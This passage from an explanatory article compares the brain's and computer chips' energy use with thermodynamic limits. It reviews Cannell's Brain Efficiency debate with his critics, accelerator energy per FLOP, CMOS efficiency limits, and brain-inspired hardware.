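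They then suppose that the brain works through this entire memory every 50 milliseconds. A FLOP on 64-bit numbers involves two inputs and one output, or 192 bits, so the brain would perform 6.24 × 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP/s. If each FLOP erases its two inputs, which total 128 bits, the minimum power is 2.37 watts. The 3 watts they allow for computing and communication is 1.26 times that minimum.

No neuron can use time as precisely as the Planck time. If a spike could arrive at any moment within 20 milliseconds, its timing would carry about 138 bits at that resolution, but only about four bits at a resolution of one millisecond. Faisal and Laughlin's simulated axon carried 2.6 to 3.5 bits per spike. Ma and Guo's figure also depends on nesting the groups of neurons inside one another, which multiplies the possible patterns. Their more conservative estimate adds the groups together instead, which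 reduces the memory to 8.24 × 10<sup>15</sup> bytes. With that number and everything else unchanged, including the Planck time, the brain would run at about 1,150 times the limit.

Ma and Guo's second way of counting gives up to 1.72 × 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP/s, but it requires all 86 billion neurons to fire at their maximum rate of 2,000 spikes a second, whereas Howarth and colleagues assumed four. In the audit above, spikes and synapses use about 12 watts at four spikes a second, so at 2,000 they would need something like 6,000 watts. Ma and Guo's result shows only that the Landauer limit does not rule out their estimate of the brain's capacity, though they take it as support for that estimate.

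Sharma takes 10<sup>16</sup> operations a second as the central value from published estimates of 10<sup>15</sup> to 10<sup>17</sup>. At 20 watts, the brain would then perform 5 × 10<sup>14</sup> operations per joule. The Landauer limit at room temperature allows 3.5 × 10<sup>20</sup> erasures per joule, about 700,000 times as many.

| | Ma and Guo | Sharma | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operations per second | 6.24 × 10<sup>18</sup> | 10<sup>16</sup> | 624 |
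| Bits erased per operation | 128 | 1 | 128 |
| Power counted | 3 watts | 20 watts | 6.7 |
| Energy use as a multiple of the limit | 1.26 | about 700,000 | over 500,000 |

The three ratios multiply to about 530,000, which accounts for almost the whole disagreement, and slightly different temperatures account for the rest. Sharma acknowledges that operations and erasures are not really the same unit, so treating each operation as one bit may make the brain look further from the limit than it is. The gap would be about 70,000 with Davidson and colleagues' figure of ten erasures per FLOP, and about 5,500 with 128. Using a power of 3 watts instead of 20 would then reduce the gap from 5,500 to roughly 800. Only Ma and Guo's count of operations would close the remaining gap, and that count has the least support of the three figures.

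### Protein synthesis

Cells come close to the Landauer limit when they make proteins. A ribosome, the molecular machine that assembles proteins, reads a genetic message and adds one amino acid at a time to a growing chain. Christopher Kempes, Wolpert and colleagues calculated in 2017 that the energy a ribosome uses for each amino acid is about one order of magnitude above the limit. Wolpert later recalled the gap as about two orders of magnitude.

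A rough calculation gives a result between the two. Choosing one of 20 amino acids specifies about 4.3 bits (log<sub>2</sub> 20), for which the Landauer limit is about 3 kT. A cell uses the energy of about four ATP molecules, or 100 kT, to add each amino acid to a protein, which is about 33 times the limit.

The ribosome shows that warm, wet, evolved machinery can process information while wasting little energy. But a ribosome works on molecules it is already touching, and it adds at most a few dozen amino acids a second. A neuron has to send its signal across millimetres or centimetres within milliseconds, which means changing the voltage along its whole axon and then pumping out the ions that entered.

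## The dispute over whether the brain is near a practical limit

The best-known claim that the brain is inefficient is also based on the ions that neurons move. In late 2021, Yudkowsky wrote that the brain uses about half a million times more energy than the thermodynamic limit for its temperature, which later writers rounded up to six orders of magnitude. He reasoned that each signal moves thousands of ions across the membrane all along a neuron's fibres, and the neuron has to pump them back to fire again.

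Cannell reached nearly the opposite conclusion about five weeks later. In *Brain Efficiency* he put the brain within about one order of magnitude of the energy limit for a computer of its size. He calculated the minimum energy needed to hold a bit reliably, to send it along a wire and to multiply a signal by the strength of a synapse. The total came to 2 watts at most, and he allowed 10 watts for the whole brain.

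Few people examined these calculations until 2023, when Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, who had found them convincing, announced a *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell’s Brain Efficiency*. More than a hundred comments followed, several from physicists. One participant also tried to reconstruct Yudkowsky's number and found it plausible for some estimates of how much the brain computes but not for others. At the Landauer limit, 20 watts is enough for about 70 million erasures per synaptic event, so a gap of half a million is right if each event is equivalent to about 140 erasures.

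### How much energy a reliable bit needs

Cannell first argues that the Landauer limit is too low for a working computer, because a bit held with so little energy would be unreliable. A bit can be modelled as a particle in one of two hollows, separated by a wall of height E. Heat can push the particle over the wall, with a probability of roughly e<sup>−E/kT</sup> per attempt. At room temperature, kT is 0.026 electronvolts (eV). With a wall of 0.02 eV, close to the Landauer limit, the particle crosses on almost half of its attempts. At 0.1 eV it crosses about one time in fifty, and at 1 eV about once in 6 × 10<sup>16</sup>. A graphics chip flips bits some 10<sup>19</sup> times a second, so it needs a wall near 1 eV. Cannell therefore assumes that every bit takes between 0.1 and 1 eV, which is up to 56 times the Landauer limit.

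In *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation*, the pseudonymous critic DaemonicSigil mainly objects that the formula gives the energy needed to hold a bit, and that a machine need not lose this energy when it erases the bit. Once a computer has finished with a bit, it no longer matters if heat flips it, so the computer can lower the energy barrier protecting the bit before erasing it.

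DaemonicSigil tested this with a simulation in *Time and energy costs to erase a bit* (2023). The simplest way to erase a well-protected bit is to raise the floor under one hollow until the particle spills over the wall, which took about 20 kT on average. A method that used less energy had four positions in a row. The outer two held the bit, and the inner two started at high energy and formed the wall. The inner positions then sank while the outer ones rose, so the particle moved inwards from whichever side it was on. Lowering one position gave back most of the energy spent on raising another. Once the wall was gone, an ordinary slow erasure pushed the particle to the chosen side. The whole procedure took 0.81 kT, or 0.02 eV, and failed once in 10<sup>15</sup> tries.

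Cannell objected that 0.81 kT was only an average over many trials, which is different from erasing one particular bit reliably. But the average is over the energy used, and the failure rate applies to each erasure. He also argued that lowering the wall amounts to moving another bit, which must itself take about 40 kT. DaemonicSigil answered that the wall moves in exactly the same way every time, so its movement stores no information and leaves nothing to erase. Jun and colleagues' control runs support this answer, since lowering and raising the wall without erasing a bit took almost no work.

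Both sides also appealed to the same papers. Landauer wrote in 1961 that an irreversible step typically releases heat "of the order of kT", then worked through two example devices in which errors become rarer as the energy rises. Cannell treated this trade-off as a stricter limit on all devices. Landauer called the examples representative, which is weaker than saying that every device must behave like them. Cannell's strongest quotation came from Michael Frank, the reversible-computing engineer now at Vaire, who had written that a reliable irreversible device at room temperature must dissipate about 1 eV per operation, "full stop, end of story".

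Frank eventually joined the discussion and explained that he had meant conventional designs, which erase a bit by throwing away the energy of its signal. He wrote that more complicated methods can in theory get closer to kT ln 2, but that they generally take longer, and that most analyses leave out the energy needed to run the controls. In DaemonicSigil's simulation, the reliable erasure took nearly nine times as long as erasing a bit with no wall to protect it.

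Frank's explanation largely settles this step. One electronvolt is a good estimate for chips as people build them, and physics permits less.

### What a wire loses

Wires matter most to Cannell's total. He divides a wire into tiles about one nanometre long, roughly the wavelength of an electron with 1 eV of energy, and treats each tile as a tiny computer that copies a bit from its neighbour and erases the one it held. Each copy uses up to 1 eV. That comes to about 100 femtojoules per bit per millimetre (a femtojoule is 10<sup>-15</sup> joules), or 10 with weaker signals and error correction.

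Real wires on chips do use 10 to 100 femtojoules per bit per millimetre, and Cannell regards the match as strong evidence for his model. For the brain, he assumes axons and dendrites carry an average of 10 bits a second. His result of about 1 watt implies a total length of around a million kilometres.

Thermodynamics sets no minimum energy for moving a bit. DaemonicSigil's example is a hard disk drifting through space, which carries its data any distance without using energy. Cannell accepts this for light in a fibre, but he thinks ordinary wires have to refresh the signal at every tile, or noise would build up and destroy it.

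In *My side of an argument with Jacob Cannell about chip interconnect losses* (2023), the physicist Steven Byrnes disputes treating a wire as a chain of tiles. When the voltage at one end of a wire a tenth of a millimetre long is raised over a tenth of a nanosecond, it rises along the whole wire almost at once, because light travels three centimetres in that time. Neighbouring nanometres therefore never hold different values, and the wire has no old bits to erase. Noise doesn't build up from tile to tile either. By the standard formula, thermal noise in a typical wire at a billion cycles a second is about 0.015 millivolts, far below even a 10-millivolt signal.

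spxtr, the pseudonym of a physicist who works in nanoelectronics, made the same criticism more bluntly, calling Cannell's model "unphysical". Signals do not hop along a wire from electron to electron. Electric and magnetic fields in and around the wire carry them, and the electrons hardly move.

Chip wires lose so much energy because they run at the same voltage as the transistors. A wire and the metal near it form a capacitor, and charging it to a voltage V takes energy proportional to V². Transistors need about 500 millivolts to switch reliably, but Byrnes calculates that 0.7 millivolts would be enough to send a bit down the wire. Using one voltage for both is much easier, but it means the wires run at about 700 times the voltage they need and lose some 500,000 times as much energy as necessary.

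This also explains why Cannell's model gave the right answer for chips. With typical wire capacitances, Byrnes's method predicts about 12 femtojoules per millimetre, which is in the same range as Cannell's prediction and the measurements. Because both models fit present chips, these measurements can't show which one is right. The models' predictions differ for wires that don't have to drive a transistor directly.

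spxtr worked out such a case, a thick coaxial cable 100 metres long with one watt of signal going in. About nine-tenths of the watt turns into heat along the way. By Claude Shannon's formula for the capacity of a noisy channel, the cable could carry 160 billion bits a second, so the loss is less than 0.06 femtojoules per bit per millimetre. Cannell's lower figure is more than 150 times higher. No real receiver could extract quite that many bits from so strong a signal, but a weaker signal makes the comparison worse for Cannell. At one milliwatt, the capacity falls by only about a third and the loss per bit by a factor of nearly 700.

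Cannell said he would change his mind at once if someone found an ordinary wire that measurably used less than 2 femtojoules per bit per millimetre. Byrnes suggested testing this by sending 40 billion bits a second through a coiled 30-metre Ethernet cable in an insulated box, but nobody appears to have done the experiment. By Cannell's figure, the cable should give off at least 2.4 watts of heat, while Byrnes expected less than 0.05 watts.

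*How Interconnects Work*, in the engineering magazine Signal Integrity Journal, provides a rough substitute. It reports that a one-volt signal delivers 10 milliwatts to a typical pair of copper lines. At that power, a link running at 112 billion bits a second would have about 90 femtojoules per bit for the entire trip. Any such link longer than 4.5 centimetres would fall below Cannell's threshold, and links on circuit boards are often longer than that.

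Cannell replied that such cables are enormous compared with the wires inside a chip or a brain. He called his use of the word "fundamental" regrettable and restated the limit as a trade-off, in which thicker or slower wires can use less energy. He estimates that the thinnest axons use about 100 femtojoules per bit per millimetre, and myelinated ones about 5, much like copper. He thinks evolution and engineers, working with such different materials, would be unlikely to have arrived at the same numbers unless a real barrier constrained both.

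Byrnes's explanation for chips may also apply to axons. Charging a bare axon 0.3 micrometres thick to a tenth of a volt takes about 50 femtojoules per millimetre, assuming the textbook capacitance for a cell membrane. Ion channels, like transistors, are switches that need a voltage well above thermal noise. Brains and chips could therefore lose similar amounts of energy because both charge thin wires to such voltages, even if neither is near a limit on sending information.

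Cannell took the idea of tiles from Ralph Cavin and Victor Zhirnov, engineers who studied how far electronics can shrink. A commenter on Byrnes's essay checked their papers and found that Cavin and Zhirnov had used tiles for a different purpose. They imagined a chip with switches as small and tightly packed as possible, where each switch must pass its output to about four others. The energy they assigned to a tile of wire was the energy needed to copy the output reliably. For longer wires, they used the same capacitor formula as Byrnes.

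Better wiring would still be hard to build. Byrnes lists several ways to operate switches from low-voltage wires, including tiny mechanical contacts and nanoscale converters that raise the voltage just before each transistor. Some have been demonstrated in laboratories, and the US National Science Foundation spent $50 million over ten years on a centre to work on the problem, but Byrnes is not "holding [his] breath" for any of them to reach commercial chips.

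Light has a similar difficulty, because its wavelength is about a thousand times longer than an electron's, which makes optical parts bulky. A group at Berkeley saw a possible way to build optical links that use one femtojoule per bit at any distance within a chip. On Cannell's figures, these would save energy on connections longer than 6 to 60 micrometres. He estimated that replacing the longest half of a chip's wiring might halve its losses. Superconducting wires need cooling. DaemonicSigil considers this acceptable, since some already work at the temperature of liquid nitrogen, but Cannell considers it impractical for the foreseeable future.

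### Multiplying with ions

Neuroscientists often describe a synaptic event as multiplying the incoming signal by the synapse's strength. Cannell asks how much energy this multiplication needs at eight-bit precision, or 256 distinguishable levels.

A synapse represents the result by the number of ions that cross a membrane, and random motion makes that number fluctuate. If N ions cross on average, the count varies by about √N. To tell 256 levels apart, the spacing between them, N/256, must be at least as large as the fluctuation. That requires N to be at least 256², or 65,536, which Cannell rounds to 100,000. At a little under 0.1 eV per ion, each synaptic event takes about 6,000 eV. With 10<sup>14</sup> to 10<sup>15</sup> events a second, the whole brain would use 0.1 to 1 watt. Cannell notes that about 100,000 ions do cross the membrane when a typical synapse receives a signal.

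DaemonicSigil replies that physics does not require multiplying this way. A digital circuit represents eight bits with eight particles instead of 65,536. Two 8-bit inputs contain 16 bits, and erasing all of them at about 0.02 eV each takes 0.32 eV, nearly 20,000 times less than Cannell's figure.

The figure of 0.32 eV leaves out the multiplier's intermediate steps. The standard circuit erases about 512 bits, which would take around 9 eV at the Landauer limit unless the circuit ran reversibly. The synapse does well compared with conventional chips, which are much further from the limit. A digital multiplier has about 3,000 transistors, and at 1 eV each they would use 3,000 eV, not counting the wires. Cannell also points out that a synapse stores its strength and adjusts it as the brain learns, and he thinks a circuit that did all this would need at least 10,000 transistors.

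Yudkowsky didn't dispute that comparison. In the prize discussion he asked several times why a synapse should need 10,000 signalling molecules and thousands of ions to pass on one spike, and he complained that listing what a synapse does didn't answer the question. He also asked why Cannell had chosen eight bits. Cannell replied that artificial neural networks need about five to eight bits per connection to learn well, and that measurements in the hippocampus, a region involved in memory, suggest a precision of about five bits. He added that eight bits is close to the precision at which digital multipliers start to outperform analog ones.

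The choice of precision matters because each additional bit quadruples the number of ions needed. Five bits would need only 1,024. If typical synapses have five-bit precision and use 100,000 ions, they use about a hundred times more than Cannell's formula requires. He accepts that most synapses are less precise than eight bits, but argues that the most precise ones use most of the energy.

### Size and heat

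Cannell limits his conclusion to computers of the brain's size because a smaller brain would have shorter wires. He estimates that the brain is ten to a hundred times wider than it has to be, and he thinks heat is one reason it isn't smaller.

His calculation treats the brain as an object that can lose heat only by radiation. Ten watts spread over 0.01 square metres is 1,000 watts per square metre, about as strong as sunlight on the ground, and a surface radiating that much heat would settle at about 90 °C. If the brain were ten times narrower and used the same power, its surface would have to radiate a hundred times as much heat per square metre and would reach about 1,180 K, which is hot enough to melt aluminium.

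The surface area in this calculation is too small. A sphere with the volume Cannell assumes, 1,000 cubic centimetres, has a surface of nearly 0.05 square metres, and at 10 watts its temperature would settle well below freezing. A critic in the prize discussion made the more basic objection that brains and chips lose heat mainly to a fluid that flows past or through them. The critic also noted that a smaller brain would use less power, since shorter wires lose less energy in Cannell's own model. If all the power went into wiring, halving the brain's width would halve the heat. That heat would have a quarter of the surface to escape through but only half as far to travel, so the temperature would stay the same.

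Cannell replied that he had meant the glowing brain only as a starting point, and that shrinking a brain doesn't reduce the energy its synapses use, because that energy doesn't depend on distance. He is right about the synapses. By his numbers, they could use as much energy as the wiring, so a smaller brain would need stronger cooling. But he agreed that the brain is nowhere near the technological limits of cooling. A litre of water per minute, warming by 10 °C, removes about 700 watts of heat. Heat may well help explain the size of the human head, but it only weakly constrains a machine that can pump coolant.

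### Comparing the two estimates

The two sides mostly agree about how much energy the brain uses, but they disagree about the minimum to compare it with. The table shows this by comparing both estimates for a single synaptic event. It assumes Cannell's 10 watts and 10<sup>14</sup> events a second, and uses the upper end of his range for wires.

| Energy per synaptic event | Cannell's minimum | DaemonicSigil's minimum |
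|---|---|---|
| Sending the signal | 62,000 eV | 0 |
| Multiplying at 8-bit precision | 6,000 eV | 0.32 eV |
| Total | 68,000 eV | 0.32 eV |
| What the brain uses | 620,000 eV | 620,000 eV |
| Brain's use as a multiple of the minimum | 9 | about 2 million |

Cannell's "one order of magnitude" and Yudkowsky's "six" are therefore both reasonable, because they answer different questions. The critics have established that thermodynamics allows a machine about a million times more efficient than the brain at the same multiplications, but they have not shown how to build one. Cannell has made a good case that today's kind of switches and wires, packed as tightly as the brain's, could not do the same work for much less energy.

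Even as a practical estimate, his minimum depends heavily on disputed assumptions. More than nine-tenths of it is the energy used by wires, the part of his argument that the critics weakened most. If a machine's wires ran at the voltage Byrnes considers sufficient, the energy needed to send the signal would fall below 1 eV, and the brain would use about 100 times the minimum instead of nine times. Assuming five-bit synapses as well would raise the ratio to several thousand.

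### Whether every synaptic event is useful work

The estimates in both columns of the table depend on the brain needing all 10<sup>14</sup> multiplications. One critic in the prize discussion accused Cannell of counting "every bit of noise" as useful work. Engineers can often remove many connections from an artificial neural network without changing much of what it does, and the critic expected the same to be true of neurons.

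The critic compared the brain to a box of gas. Simulating every particle in the box might take 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s, but nobody would say that the gas itself performs that many. Likewise, imitating each synapse may take far more computation than thinking as well as a person. A commenter on *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony* (2023), Gietelink Oldenziel's announcement of the results, noted that Carlsmith had distinguished between these and had not tried to measure how much computation the brain itself does.

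Cannell answered that the same complaint applies to any computer. A badly written program may waste most of a graphics chip's capacity, but people still rate the chip by the operations it could perform. He considers how well the brain uses its synapses to be a question about its software.

That is a fair way to compare hardware, but an efficient synapse doesn't guarantee efficient thinking. Someone who takes a minute to multiply two four-digit numbers uses about 1,200 joules. A computer that matches Frontier's 12 trillionths of a joule per operation uses about 10<sup>14</sup> times less. Brains are unusually bad at long multiplication, and the gap would be vastly smaller for recognising a face. Cannell believes the brain's software is good too, partly because evolution shaped it along with the hardware, but he calls his argument for this "softer and less quantitative".

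### What Cannell conceded

A critic said that Cannell often used "thermodynamic limits" as shorthand for something weaker, and Cannell promised in reply to write "limits for conventional computation". The full claim is that the brain is near the best that irreversible computers can do unless someone makes reversible computing or low-loss wiring practical.

Cannell wrote that a future reversible computer could "obviously" be more efficient than the brain, though he doubts that it would be practical on Earth any time soon. He does not think this concession hurts his case. He was arguing against the idea that an AI running on ordinary chips could rewrite its own software and quickly become many orders of magnitude more capable. Critics replied that thermodynamics doesn't limit improvements in software, and that an AI good at engineering might invent the hardware he had set aside. He answered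 the first point with his argument about the brain's software, and the second by pointing to the time and resources that new hardware takes.

Byrnes doubted that the dispute mattered much for AI. He wrote that if a machine as capable as a person used 1,000 times the brain's power, its electricity would still cost less than the minimum wage. Cannell largely agreed, but added that such machines would use 20 kilowatts each, so all the power the world generates would run only about 250 million of them.

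Gietelink Oldenziel gave $150 each to Byrnes, DaemonicSigil, spxtr and Ege Erdil, who had first suggested testing Cannell's limit on a real cable. Cannell paid part of the prize money. The awards were for advancing the debate, and Gietelink Oldenziel, who describes himself as a layman in these subjects, did not rule on who was right. He had once given a talk presenting Cannell's view, but after the contest he was "much more skeptical" of it. He thought the model of wires as tiles was probably invalid, though he still found sense in much of what Cannell had written about the trade-offs between size, speed and energy.

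## How close computer chips are to the brain and to the limits

Cannell and his critics disagreed about the least energy a computation could use. The energy that current chips use is easier to determine, because manufacturers publish each chip's speed and power.

AI runs mostly on accelerators, chips that do many thousands of multiplications and additions at once. They can work with numbers of different lengths, and shorter numbers take less energy to multiply and move. Shorter numbers are also less precise, since a 16-bit number can have 65,536 different values and a 4-bit number only 16, but neural networks, the programs behind present AI, still work well with them.

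The table gives energy per FLOP in femtojoules (10<sup>-15</sup> joules). NVIDIA publishes the speeds of Rubin, its newest chip in the table, and Tom's Hardware reports a power of 2,300 watts. The B300 figures come from SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA B300*. Maia 200's power comes from Microsoft's *Maia 200*, and its speeds come from a comparison in heise's *Microsoft Azure*. That comparison also covers the Google and Amazon chips but only estimates their power.

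| Chip | Year | Power (watts) | 16-bit FLOP (fJ) | 8-bit FLOP (fJ) | 4-bit FLOP (fJ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA H100 | 2022 | 700 | 710 | | |
| NVIDIA B300 | 2025 | 1,200 | 530 | 270 | 89 |
| Google TPU v7 | 2025 | 1,000 | 430 | 220 | |
| Amazon Trainium 3 | 2025 | 700 | 1,000 | 280 | 280 |
| Microsoft Maia 200 | 2026 | 750 | 590 | 150 | 74 |
| NVIDIA Rubin | 2026 | 2,300 | 580 | 130 | 66 |

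These are best cases, because they assume that each chip runs at top speed and leave out the equipment around it. SemiAnalysis estimates that a data centre uses 1,900 watts in total for each B300, which raises the chip's energy per FLOP by nearly 60 per cent. NVIDIA's plan for a 100-megawatt data centre has 40,000 Rubin chips, or 2,500 watts for each chip and everything that supports it. That leaves so little for cooling and networking that the chips would probably have to run below full power.

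According to *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, the energy efficiency of leading accelerators has doubled about every two years. At that rate, a chip from 2026 would use just over a quarter of the energy per FLOP that the H100 uses. Rubin does 16-bit arithmetic four times as fast as the H100 but draws 3.3 times the power, so NVIDIA has cut the energy per 16-bit FLOP by only a fifth. Google's chip has cut it by about 40 per cent, if the estimate of its power is right.

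Most of the recent energy saving comes from using numbers with fewer bits. Moving a network from 16-bit arithmetic on an H100 to 4-bit arithmetic on Rubin cuts the energy per FLOP about elevenfold. Engineers can halve the number of bits only twice more, from four to two and then to one.

### Chips, brains and the Landauer limit on one scale

| Operation | Energy (fJ) |
|---|---|
| 64-bit FLOP on the Frontier supercomputer | 12,000 |
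| 16-bit FLOP on Rubin | 580 |
| One synaptic event in the brain, at 10<sup>14</sup> events a second | 200 |
| 4-bit FLOP on Rubin | 66 |
| Brain activity worth one FLOP, at 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s | 20 |
| Ten bit erasures at the Landauer limit | 0.00003 |

An 8-bit FLOP on Rubin uses nearly five million times the Landauer limit for ten erasures, so chips are still far above that limit. How their efficiency compares with the brain's is much less certain. If the brain performs 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s, Carlsmith's central estimate, it uses about a third as much energy per FLOP as Rubin does at 4 bits. But Carlsmith's plausible range runs from 10<sup>13</sup> to 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP/s. At the low end, Rubin is 30 times more efficient than the brain, and at the high end the brain is 330 times more efficient.

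Sharma finds a larger advantage for the brain, roughly 30 to 3,000 times. This is partly because Sharma allows 1,000 femtojoules per FLOP for chips, to cover cooling, data movement and idle time. That figure is fairer for a working data centre than any in the first table.

The units in the second table do not convert neatly into one another. A synaptic event might be equivalent to one FLOP or a hundred, and it includes work that a FLOP does not, such as carrying the signal to the synapse. The number of bits a FLOP erases depends on the circuit.

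Comparisons of energy also depend on what people include, so *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* recommends always stating what is counted. The brain's 20 watts cover its wiring and the upkeep of its cells, but not the heart that pumps its blood or the gut that digests its food. Counting the whole body would multiply that figure by five. A chip's rated power likewise leaves out the pumps that cool it.

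### Where a chip's energy goes

Arithmetic uses little of a chip's energy. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) collects typical figures for CMOS, the transistor technology in nearly all present chips. A 16-bit floating-point operation (FLOP) takes about 150 femtojoules in the arithmetic circuit. Moving one bit across the chip takes 600 femtojoules, and fetching one bit from main memory takes about 5,000. Fetching a 16-bit number therefore takes about 80,000 femtojoules, as much as about 530 FLOPs.

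Wires have come to account for a larger share of a chip's energy use as transistors have shrunk. A smaller transistor takes less energy to switch, but a millimetre of wire stores about as much charge as it did 15 years ago, and a modern chip contains kilometres of it. In 2004, wires already used about half of a processor's switching energy, and Ho and colleagues think they now use most of it.

Transistors also leak current when they are off. With an older design, the H100's 80 billion transistors would lose about 520 watts to leakage, but a newer shape cuts this to around a hundredth of a watt. Much of the chip also does work other than arithmetic. The H100 has about 148,000 transistors for each 16-bit operation it completes per clock cycle, while a bare 16-bit multiplier needs about 4,800. Even if only a third of the chip serves 16-bit arithmetic, that third has about ten times as many transistors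 per operation as a bare multiplier needs.

Memory limits speed as well as energy efficiency. Rubin can read 19.2 trillion bytes a second from its memory, or 38 trillion 4-bit numbers, and can do 35,000 trillion 4-bit FLOPs a second. To keep its arithmetic circuits busy, it has to do about 900 FLOPs with every number it reads. At 5,000 femtojoules per bit, reading at full speed would take about 770 watts, a third of the chip's power, though newer memory may need less.

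Language models make it difficult for a chip to reach its top speed. They write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and for each token the chip has to read the model's weights, the learned numbers that correspond to the strengths of synapses. It does only one multiplication and one addition with each weight per token, so a chip serving a single user would spend most of its time waiting for weights and reach about 0.2 per cent of its top speed. Companies get round this by processing many users' requests together, so that the chip can use each weight it reads for all of them.

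Designers also put some memory next to the arithmetic circuits, but there is room for very little. Maia 200 has 272 megabytes on the chip and about 800 times as much in its main memory. Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* describes a "memory wall", because memory has improved more slowly than arithmetic. (Dettmers's case that chips have little room left to improve starts here.)

### Why the brain moves less data

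A synapse both stores its strength and applies it, so the brain never has to fetch the strength from elsewhere. If it did, and fetching each bit took as much energy as a chip uses to read a bit from its main memory, then 10<sup>14</sup> synaptic events a second at 4.7 bits each would take about 2,350 watts, more than a hundred times what the whole brain uses.

The brain still has to send spikes along its axons, and it needs a separate synapse for every number it stores. If the whole brain handles 10<sup>14</sup> synaptic events a second, a typical synapse handles at most about one a second and is idle the rest of the time. A chip can use the same multiplier for a billion different weights a second. Engineers have therefore accepted having to move data in exchange for far fewer circuits.

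Brains also save energy because most of their neurons are silent at any moment. In *Brain-inspired energy efficient technologies for next-generation artificial intelligence*, a review in Biological Cybernetics, Chiel, Coggan and colleagues (2026) contrast this with accelerators, which multiply whole blocks of numbers together. Doubling the number of neurons quadruples energy use in an artificial network where every neuron connects to every other, but only doubles it in the brain, where each neuron has a roughly constant number of synapses. The contrast is weaker for many recent language models, which use only part of their weights for each token.

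### How much room conventional chips have left

Ho and colleagues estimated in 2023 how efficient CMOS chips could become if engineers optimised them for nothing else. They counted the energy for switching transistors and for charging the wires between them:

E = NQ + NCLV².

Here N is the number of transistors that switch per FLOP, Q is the heat from each switch, C is the capacitance per metre of wire, L is the length of wire per transistor, and V is the voltage. They chose a plausible range for each quantity, such as 30 to 3,000 for N, and drew many random combinations of values from those ranges.

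Lowering the voltage offers one of the largest savings because the wires' energy use depends on the square of the voltage. Present chips run at about 0.7 volts, and going down to 0.1 would cut that energy by a factor of 49. In theory a transistor can still switch at 0.036 volts, but Ho and colleagues think that correcting the resulting errors would cancel the savings.

Their central estimate was 4.7 × 10<sup>15</sup> 4-bit FLOPs per joule, or about 0.2 femtojoules per operation. To compare this with the H100's 16-bit arithmetic, they assumed that operations on numbers four times as long take 16 times the energy. That left room for a 207-fold improvement in efficiency over the H100. The true figure could easily be five times higher or lower.

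Chips have since achieved little of that possible improvement. On the same assumptions, Rubin's efficiency could still improve about 170-fold at 16 bits and 310-fold at 4 bits. The two figures differ because shortening numbers from 16 bits to 4 makes Rubin nine times more efficient rather than 16 times. If efficiency grew by 40 per cent a year, a 170-fold improvement would take about 15 years.

The estimate is optimistic in one way, because it covers the short wires inside an arithmetic circuit but not trips to main memory. Improvements would run out sooner for a program that needs a lot of data. But the limit applies to only one kind of technology, since Ho and colleagues excluded reversible logic, optical signals and designs that merge memory with processing.

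Tests on real tasks show faster progress than the speeds in chip specifications. In *Intelligence Per Watt*, Saad-Falcon, Narayan and colleagues gave a million questions to more than 20 language models small enough for a personal computer, and divided each model's accuracy by the power it drew. Between 2023 and 2025, accuracy per watt for the best combination of model and chip rose by a factor of 5.3. Better models contributed a factor of 3.1, and better chips a factor of 1.7, which is about 30 per cent a year. This measure leaves out how long an answer takes, so it is not quite the energy per answer, but much of the gain came from software, which Ho and colleagues' limit does not cover.

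### The least energy a neural network needs

A layer of a neural network multiplies its inputs by weights and adds up the results. Each artificial neuron then passes on its total if it is positive and gives out zero if it is negative. Tkachenko (2025), in *Thermodynamic Bound on Energy and Negentropy Costs of Inference*, argues that only the choice between these two outcomes has to take energy. Light passing through a suitable piece of glass can in principle do the multiplying and adding reversibly, but each neuron's on-or-off state is an ordinary bit, and overwriting it releases heat. The minimum energy for one pass through a network of N neurons is

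E = 2kT ln 2 × fN,

where f is the fraction of neurons that switch off from one pass to the next. The 2 is there because about as many neurons switch on.

For a network with 10<sup>11</sup> neurons, each switching about ten times a second, Tkachenko calculates 10<sup>12</sup> erasures a second. At room temperature that takes 3 billionths of a watt. The figure is so low because it depends on the number of neurons, not on the thousands of connections each one has.

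Tkachenko calls this energy use unavoidable, but Bennett's method of running a calculation backwards could clear the on-or-off states too. In practice, such a machine would need far more energy than the bound because its signals have to stand out from noise. The bound still shows that the multiplications, which make up nearly all of a network's FLOPs, have no minimum energy requirement of their own.

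### Hardware that imitates the brain

Neuromorphic chips imitate features of neurons. Chiel and colleagues cite Intel's Loihi 2, whose artificial neurons compute and communicate with spikes to reduce power use. They warn that computing with spikes would save very little power on present accelerators, so engineers would have to design the chips and programs together.

The clearest measured gain in energy efficiency comes from keeping memory beside the processor. Dharmendra Modha and colleagues at IBM reported in Science in 2023 that their NorthPole chip, which has no separate main memory, classified 25 times as many images per joule as a graphics chip made with a comparable process. But NorthPole has only 224 megabytes of memory, so matching one Rubin chip's memory would take about 1,300 NorthPole chips.

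Analog chips store each weight as the conductance of a tiny device. Applying a voltage produces a current equal to the voltage times the conductance, and joining the wires adds the currents, so the multiplication and addition happen in the memory itself. Another IBM group described such a chip in Nature in 2023, with 35 million devices and up to 12.4 trillion operations per joule. At that peak, each operation uses about 80 femtojoules, close to the energy of a 4-bit FLOP on Rubin, though IBM used an older manufacturing process.

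Optical chips do the multiplication with light. The American company Lightmatter reported in Nature in 2025 that its processor performed 65.5 trillion 16-bit operations a second on about 80 watts, or 1,200 femtojoules per operation. This is twice what Rubin uses, partly because converting signals between electricity and light takes energy. All three groups tested networks far smaller than a leading language model, so none has shown that its method would save energy at that scale.

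### Energy per finished task

Comparing whole tasks avoids converting synaptic events into FLOPs. Suppose a person takes two hours to read a long document and write a 1,000-word summary. A brain running at 20 watts uses 144,000 joules in that time.

Suppose an AI system processes 20,000 tokens for the same task, including the document and its own notes, and uses 100 billion weights for each token. Companies rarely publish how many weights their best models use per token, so the 100 billion is a guess. At two FLOPs per weight, the task takes 4 × 10<sup>15</sup> FLOPs. With Sharma's allowance of 1,000 femtojoules per FLOP, it uses 4,000 joules, which a kettle uses in two seconds. This is 36 times less energy than the brain uses, provided the AI system's summary is good enough to use.

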